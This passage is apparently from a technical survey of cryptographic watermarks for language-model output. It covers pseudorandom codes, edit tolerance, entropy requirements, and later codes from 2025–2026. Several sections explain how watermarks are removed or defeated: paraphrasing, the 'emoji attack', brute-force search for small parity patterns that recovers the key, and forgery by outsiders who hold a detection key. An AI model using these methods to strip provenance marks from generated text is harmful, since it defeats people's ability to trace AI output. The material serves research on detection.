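| 1 (all tokens equally likely) | 1/6 | 1 in 864 | 6 × 10²³ |
| 1/2 | 1/12 | 1 in 3,456 | 6 × 10⁵⁴ |
| 1/17 (one bit per word) | 1/102 | about 1 in 250,000 | more than 10⁶⁵⁵ |

No finite text can reach these limits, because the entropy must also cover the term 8B. At one bit per word, almost nothing is left for that term as α approaches 1/102, and the required length grows without bound. Halving α to 1/204 reduces the length to 272 codewords, each of which can run to billions of symbols, but it also lowers the edit limit to about one in a million.

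The entropy and alphabet conditions also interact. A larger alphabet raises the maximum entropy, so the same text has a lower entropy rate. Multiplying 6α by the logarithm of the smallest permitted alphabet gives the entropy that each token must have on average:

6α · (2/α) · log₂(8S/α) = 12 · log₂(8S/α) bits

The factors of α outside the logarithm cancel. With two symbols and α just below 1/6, the required entropy is about 79 bits per token. It increases with the logarithm of S, and S must be at least as large as the codeword, so stronger security requires more entropy in every token, and no fixed amount is enough. Christ and colleagues, who include Golowich and Moitra, later called the entropy assumption unrealistic for this reason.

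It is unknown how far the scheme might exceed these guarantees in practice. The 2024 paper contains no implementation and, according to its NeurIPS checklist, "does not include experiments".

### Asymptotic goals and rescaling

Golowich and Moitra aimed to tolerate a constant share of edits, which they call a longstanding gold standard in coding theory. Tolerating one edit in 250,000 meets that standard because the share stays the same as the text and the security parameter grow, unlike the share in the proof by Kuditipudi and colleagues.

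Golowich and Moitra also point out that polynomial sizes such as d^(C₁·log(1/α)) are partly a matter of convention. Running the scheme with √λ in place of the security parameter λ shrinks an alphabet of λ¹⁰ tokens to λ⁵, or from 10⁴⁰ to 10²⁰ for λ = 10,000. This weakens the security by a polynomial amount, which the definitions allow, because a quantity that is negligible in √λ is also negligible in λ. They add that Christ and Gunn's code has a similar dependence on α, hidden by a choice of parameters that already scales the security down. Comparing actual sizes would require more precise assumptions about how long attacks take, and Golowich and Moitra do not pursue this.

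Rescaling can shorten the codewords and reduce S, but it doesn't change the limit of α²/24 or the entropy rate of 6α, since neither depends on λ. It also doesn't lower the figure of 6 × 10²³ tokens, which already assumes the smallest possible S.

### Larger tokens and inner codes

Golowich and Moitra also note that existing alphabets have at least thousands of tokens, and that the theorem applies equally to models that generate images, audio or video token by token. In the NeurIPS version, they acknowledge that the alphabets of typical language models are probably too small, given the entropy of natural language. They suggest grouping consecutive tokens into "mega-tokens", which would slightly weaken the robustness guarantee, and expect later work to make the scheme practical.

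Grouping tokens enlarges the alphabet quickly. Pairs of tokens from an alphabet of 131,072 give about 17 billion mega-tokens. The entropy rate does not change, because the entropy and its maximum grow in proportion. At one bit of entropy per word, however, a two-symbol code would need groups of at least 129 words.

Changing one word changes its whole group, so long groups are fragile. If an editor replaces each word with probability 5 per cent, a group of 129 words stays intact with probability 0.95¹²⁹, or about 0.1 per cent. The limit of one edit in 250,000 now applies to groups, so the guarantee covers at most about one changed word in 32 million.

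Insertions cause a further problem because they shift the boundaries of every later group. With groups of two words, "the cat / sat on / the mat" becomes "the black / cat sat / on the / mat" after one insertion, and every pair from that point on is wrong. Detect can recover the later pairs by starting one word later, but it then misreads any pairs before the insertion. If the insertion is in the middle of a codeword, Detect can therefore read only half the pairs from either starting point. With groups of 129 words, 128 evenly spaced insertions leave less than 1 per cent of the groups readable from any one starting point, however long the codeword is.

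With a small, fixed group size, the watermark would still survive edits to a constant, though smaller, share of the words. But the theorem requires an alphabet that grows with the security parameter λ. If the model's own alphabet stays fixed, the groups must lengthen in proportion to log λ. An editor can spoil every group by changing one word in each, so the tolerated share of edited words falls towards zero as λ grows.

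Golowich and Moitra propose concatenation, a more systematic remedy from coding theory. An outer code over a large alphabet produces a list of symbols, and an inner code writes each symbol as a short string over a small alphabet. The indexing code could serve as the outer code. They leave the inner code as an important direction for future work. It would have to survive edits while keeping the output random-looking, and these requirements conflict. Writing each position number in binary would keep the output random-looking, but one wrong bit would change the number and one inserted bit would shift all the numbers after it. Fixed markers between the numbers would restore the boundaries but make the code detectable, as synchronization strings would. In December 2025, Christ and colleagues obtained a binary code that survives edits, based on a different assumption.

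## 2025 and 2026: security, entropy and the codes that followed

Golowich and Moitra proved that no polynomial-time adversary can recognise their codewords without the key. In December 2025, Christ and four colleagues, including Golowich and Moitra, pointed out that an adversary with somewhat more time can, and that every other pseudorandom code at the time had the same weakness. They proposed a replacement that also works over a binary alphabet and published it at the theory conference STOC in 2026.

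### A search for small patterns

Each earlier code hides a relation among about log n of its n positions. In Christ and Gunn's code, this relation is a parity check. In Golowich and Moitra's substitution code, it links the few input bits that the secret function reads to the function's output. An attacker without the key can collect many codewords and test every set of about log n positions to see whether the parity of those bits is even noticeably more or less than half the time. There are roughly n^(log n) such sets, so the attack takes quasipolynomial time.

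The 2024 theorem still holds, because it covers only adversaries limited to a fixed power of n, and n^(log n) eventually exceeds every such power. But a real system has a fixed codeword length and pattern size, and its designer has a reason to keep the pattern small, since every extra bit weakens the signal that survives noise. Christ and colleagues cite a 2025 image watermark whose most robust version uses parity checks on only three bits. A codeword of 16,384 bits has about 730 billion sets of three, few enough for an attacker to test them all and recover the key.

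A better secret function would not stop the attack, which works on any code whose codewords contain a random string x and a bit f(x) that stays the same noticeably more than half the time when noise is added to x. Any such f is a weighted combination of parities, each over some set of the bits of x. If noise has a 1/2 chance of replacing each bit with a random one, the contribution of a parity on 20 bits shrinks by a factor of about a million. Parities over large sets therefore add almost nothing to the agreement between f(x) and its noisy copy. An f that survives noise must be correlated with the parity of some set of about log n bits, and the attacker can find that set by trying every set of that size.

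Two other results from 2025, one by Garg, Gunn and Wang and one by Döttling and colleagues, rule out a more conventional way of building pseudorandom codes. Christ and colleagues report that no black-box construction can produce these codes from public-key encryption, random oracles or even an idealised form of program obfuscation. A black-box construction uses such a tool only through its inputs and outputs. Huang and colleagues say this limit applies to codes that tolerate a constant error rate. A designer therefore has to assume that a specific problem with a suitable structure is hard.

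### Scrambled polynomials

Christ and colleagues avoid small patterns by starting from Reed-Solomon codes, a standard family of error-correcting codes. The encoder draws a random polynomial of degree at most k over a finite field of about n elements and lists its values at n points. When k = 1, the polynomial is a line, and any two values are independent but together determine all the others. In general, any k + 1 values are independent and uniformly random, so a search over sets of at most k + 1 values finds no pattern. The construction uses k = n^(1/5), which grows faster than log n.

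A decoder that looks at all the values together can recover the polynomial even if noise has spoiled most of them. To hide this structure from everyone else, the scheme scrambles the values in three ways:

1. It replaces each value with a random one with some fixed probability.
2. It reorders the n positions using a secret permutation.
3. It relabels the field elements at each position, using a different secret permutation for each.

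Each codeword gets fresh noise, but the permutations are part of the key and stay the same. The permuted codes conjecture states that no efficient algorithm can distinguish polynomially many of these codewords from random strings. Its general form covers every linear code in which any set of symbols up to some power of n in size looks uniformly random.

Dropping any of the three steps makes the general conjecture false. Earlier researchers broke a version without noise. Without the relabelling, Christ and colleagues can recognise Reed-Solomon codewords from a constant number of samples. The codewords' values at any one position are then the values of low-degree polynomials at the same hidden point, so they satisfy algebraic relations that random values would not. Without the reordering, relabelling a binary code only adds a fixed mask, which cancels when an attacker adds two codewords. The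 attacker can then recognise the sum with an ordinary decoder.

The evidence for the full conjecture is limited. The conjecture follows from the permuted puzzles conjecture, which cryptographers introduced for private database look-ups, but that one is also fairly new. Christ and colleagues prove that, over an alphabet of constant size, about log n scrambled codewords are close to random even for an attacker with unlimited computing power. The proof does not cover the Reed-Solomon codes in the new construction, because their alphabet grows with n. Christ and colleagues found no counterexample, and they consider it plausible that even attacks running in time 2^(n^c), for some constant c, would fail. They leave open whether a more standard assumption, such as learning parity with noise, could give the same level of security. In 2026, Mazor and colleagues still described the conjecture as non-standard.

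### Reading damaged position numbers

The new code keeps the idea of sending positions. The encoder picks 4n^(4/5) positions at random and writes each position number in binary, followed by the scrambled value at that position. Plain binary numbers looked too fragile as an inner code for the 2024 scheme, but this decoder copes with the damage by guessing:

1. It slides a window, as long as one position and value, along the received string one bit at a time.
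2. For each window, it lists every position and value whose binary spelling is within a small edit distance.
3. It undoes the scrambling and files each candidate value under its position.
4. It searches for a low-degree polynomial that agrees with a candidate at n^(4/5) or more positions, and reports a codeword if it finds one.

Most of the candidates are wrong, but wrong candidates almost never lie on the same low-degree polynomial. The search in the last step is called list recovery, and efficient algorithms for doing it with Reed-Solomon codes have existed since the 1990s.

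Theorem 5.6 allows edits to 1 in 400 bits, counting a substitution as two edits. If n is about a million, each pair of position and value takes 40 bits, so there is on average at most one edit per ten pairs, and at least 90 per cent of the pairs stay intact. As n grows, the pairs become longer and most of them may eventually contain an edit. The decoder therefore has to consider approximate matches as well as exact ones.

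The code survives these edits even if the editor holds the key and has unlimited computing power, because list recovery works with enough correct candidates, whichever pairs the editor spoils. Golowich and Moitra's substitution code does not have this protection once an editor knows the secret shuffle. With the new code, a provider could give outsiders the detection key without making the watermark easier to remove. But outsiders could also use the key to recognise watermarked text and possibly to forge the watermark, and preventing forgery requires a separate defence.

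### The cost of low entropy

The watermark built on this code treats each token as a string of bits. In its theorem, α is the entropy per binary token, not the constant of the 2024 theorem. When the entropy is low, the fraction of positions where the text matches the codeword exceeds one half by only order α². The code must therefore tolerate substitutions in almost half the bits even if nobody edits the text.

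The Reed-Solomon version cannot do this because, with so many wrong bits, each window has too many plausible readings and the candidate lists become too long for list recovery. Much of the problem comes from the position numbers, which take up half the bits and carry no information about the polynomial. Christ and colleagues therefore use folded Reed-Solomon codes, which group s = 8/α⁴ values under one position number. The general conjecture does not cover folded codes, because they are not linear over their enlarged alphabet, so undetectability depends on a variant of the conjecture made for them.

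The resulting watermark tolerates a share of edits of order α⁷, up to logarithmic factors, and detection takes time λ^(O(1/α⁴)). It is the first undetectable watermark proved to survive a constant share of edits at a constant entropy per token. The constants are extreme for ordinary text, however. One bit of entropy in a 17-bit token is 1/17 of a bit per binary token. The theorem requires this figure to exceed 8α, so α must be below 1/136. At that limit, ignoring constants and logarithms, the watermark tolerates about one edit in 10¹⁵, and s, which appears in the exponent of the detection time, is about 2.7 billion. The new theorem works with any vocabulary, whereas the 2024 theorem allowed about one edit in 250,000 for the same text but required an impossibly large vocabulary.

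### One bit per token

Mazor and colleagues asked in April 2026 whether a watermark could work when the vocabulary is large but most tokens carry only about one bit of entropy. The 2024 scheme cannot do this because the entropy it needs per token grows at least in proportion to log λ. They consider this requirement somewhat inherent in a scheme designed to survive very high edit rates, and support this with a counting argument.

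Suppose a user asks for 2L words, each "Zero" or "One" with equal probability. An editor who may replace half of them can produce any sequence that differs from the response in at most L places. These make up more than half of all possible sequences. For four words, they number 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 out of 16. If a watermark survived every such change, its detector would have to flag more than half of all sequences, including ones that nobody generated with the model. Therefore, no sound watermark can survive adversarial changes to half of these one-bit tokens.

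Their own scheme uses a secret hash to assign each token a bit, so each token carries one bit of a binary codeword. At each step, it draws two candidate tokens from the model. If their hashes differ, it outputs the one whose hash matches the current codeword bit. Otherwise, it picks one of the two at random. Like Christ and Gunn's rule for bits, this preserves the model's distribution.

If no token has a probability above 1/2, the two candidates differ at least half the time, and a random hash separates two different tokens half the time. The codeword therefore determines the choice in at least a quarter of the draws. In the remaining draws, the hash matches the codeword by chance half the time, so the total match rate is at least 5/8.

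Mazor and colleagues use one hash for each codeword. A fresh hash for every token would keep the errors independent, but after one deletion the detector could no longer match hashes to tokens. An unlucky hash can ruin a whole codeword, for example by assigning the same bit to "Zero" and "One", but the detector needs only one good codeword.

If learning parity with noise is hard even for subexponential-time adversaries, the scheme survives random substitutions of any constant share of tokens below one half. The editor may choose in advance how to replace each token, such as with a synonym, but the occurrences that change are random. For adversarial edits, Mazor and colleagues use the December 2025 code and assume its conjecture. If a share δ of the tokens have at least one bit of entropy each, the watermark tolerates an edit rate of order δ⁴, up to logarithmic factors. If a quarter of the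 tokens qualify, δ⁴ is 1/256. The hidden constant could make the actual limit much smaller, but the scheme no longer spreads each token's entropy over 17 bits.

### Public keys and longer messages

The December 2025 code has no public-key version. Huang and colleagues explain that encoding requires the secret permutations, and that publishing them would undermine the conjecture. In May 2026 they gave the first public-key binary code for adversarial edits, under the same assumptions as Christ and Gunn's code.

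The construction uses a randomised embedding that turns edits into substitutions. The embedding reads a string from left to right and copies its bits into a longer string. At each step, public random bits determine whether it moves to the next bit or copies the same one again. After an insertion or deletion, its positions in the original and edited strings no longer match, but the random repeats tend to realign them. With constant probability, k edits cause on the order of k² substitutions.

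The encoder inverts this embedding on a substitution codeword, and the decoder applies the embedding before running the substitution decoder. Most codewords are not valid embeddings, because repeated copies of a bit have to match, so the encoder flips the conflicting bits. This adds errors in up to about a quarter of the positions.

Because the number of errors grows with the square of the number of edits, a block of N bits survives only about √N edits. Ignoring constants, this is 1 per cent of a block of 10,000 bits and 0.1 per cent of a block of a million bits. Splitting a long codeword into many blocks does not raise the tolerated share, which falls towards zero as the security parameter grows. The editor must also choose the changes independently of the key and the codeword.

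| Code | Alphabet | Edits tolerated | Who can encode |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 indexing code | Grows with λ | Any constant share below one | Key holder, or anyone if the inner code is public-key |
| December 2025 permuted code | Binary | 1 in 400 | Key holder |
| May 2026 embedding code | Binary | n^(1 − c) edits in n bits, for any constant c between 0 and 1 | Anyone |

Huang and colleagues also extended the 2024 code, which can only show that a text is marked, to carry a message. The encoder draws a short random seed and protects it with an ordinary error-correcting code. It represents each resulting 1 with an indexing codeword and each 0 with a random string. It then encodes the message to withstand edits, masks it with symbols generated from the seed, and inserts the blocks that represent the seed at random places in the result. The decoder looks for these blocks, recovers the seed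 even if some of them fail, and removes the mask.

For any small ε, the code uses a fraction 1 − ε of the codeword's capacity for the message and tolerates insertions and deletions amounting to almost a fraction ε of the codeword. This trade-off is essentially the best possible, but the alphabet still grows with the security parameter. Huang and colleagues assume local weak pseudorandom functions in their theorem, but list Christ and Gunn's assumptions in their comparison of results. The public-key version would need a public-key substitution code such as Christ and Gunn's, because Golowich and Moitra's substitution code is not public-key.

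### What a limit on edits leaves out

Huang and colleagues say that edits naturally model paraphrasing, among other changes, but a paraphrase can easily exceed the limits in these theorems. For example, turning "the committee rejected the proposal because it cost too much" into "because of its expense, the plan was turned down by the committee" takes eleven word edits, and the original has only ten words.

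Kim, An and Han (2026), in *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands*, compared how random edits and paraphrase affect watermarks for diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of a response out of order. For each watermark, they generated 270 responses to 90 prompts. They deleted, inserted or replaced 20 per cent of the tokens at random, or had the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct paraphrase the text. They set the detection thresholds to flag 1 per cent of unwatermarked texts that had undergone the same change.

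| Change to the text | New watermark detected | Earlier watermark detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 96.3% |
| 20% of tokens deleted | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| 20% inserted | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| 20% replaced | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| Paraphrase | 4.1% | 8.5% |

Both watermarks in the table favour certain tokens according to a key and the neighbouring words. None of the watermarks in the experiment uses a pseudorandom code, so the percentages do not apply to Golowich and Moitra's scheme. But they show that a watermark can survive random changes to a fifth of the tokens and still almost disappear after a paraphrase.

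A user can also plan the edits before the model writes. In the "emoji attack", the user asks the model to put a particular emoji after every token, then deletes the emojis, which removes half the text without harming the response. Mazor and colleagues note that schemes like theirs can easily adapt to the standard version, but that emojis in random places are harder to handle.

Zhang and colleagues proved in 2023 that no watermark can withstand an adversary who can turn any response into a random response of the same quality. Christ and colleagues therefore consider only restricted adversaries, such as those who make a limited number of edits. Golowich and Moitra's examples, the synonym attack and the honest copy editor, are of this kind.
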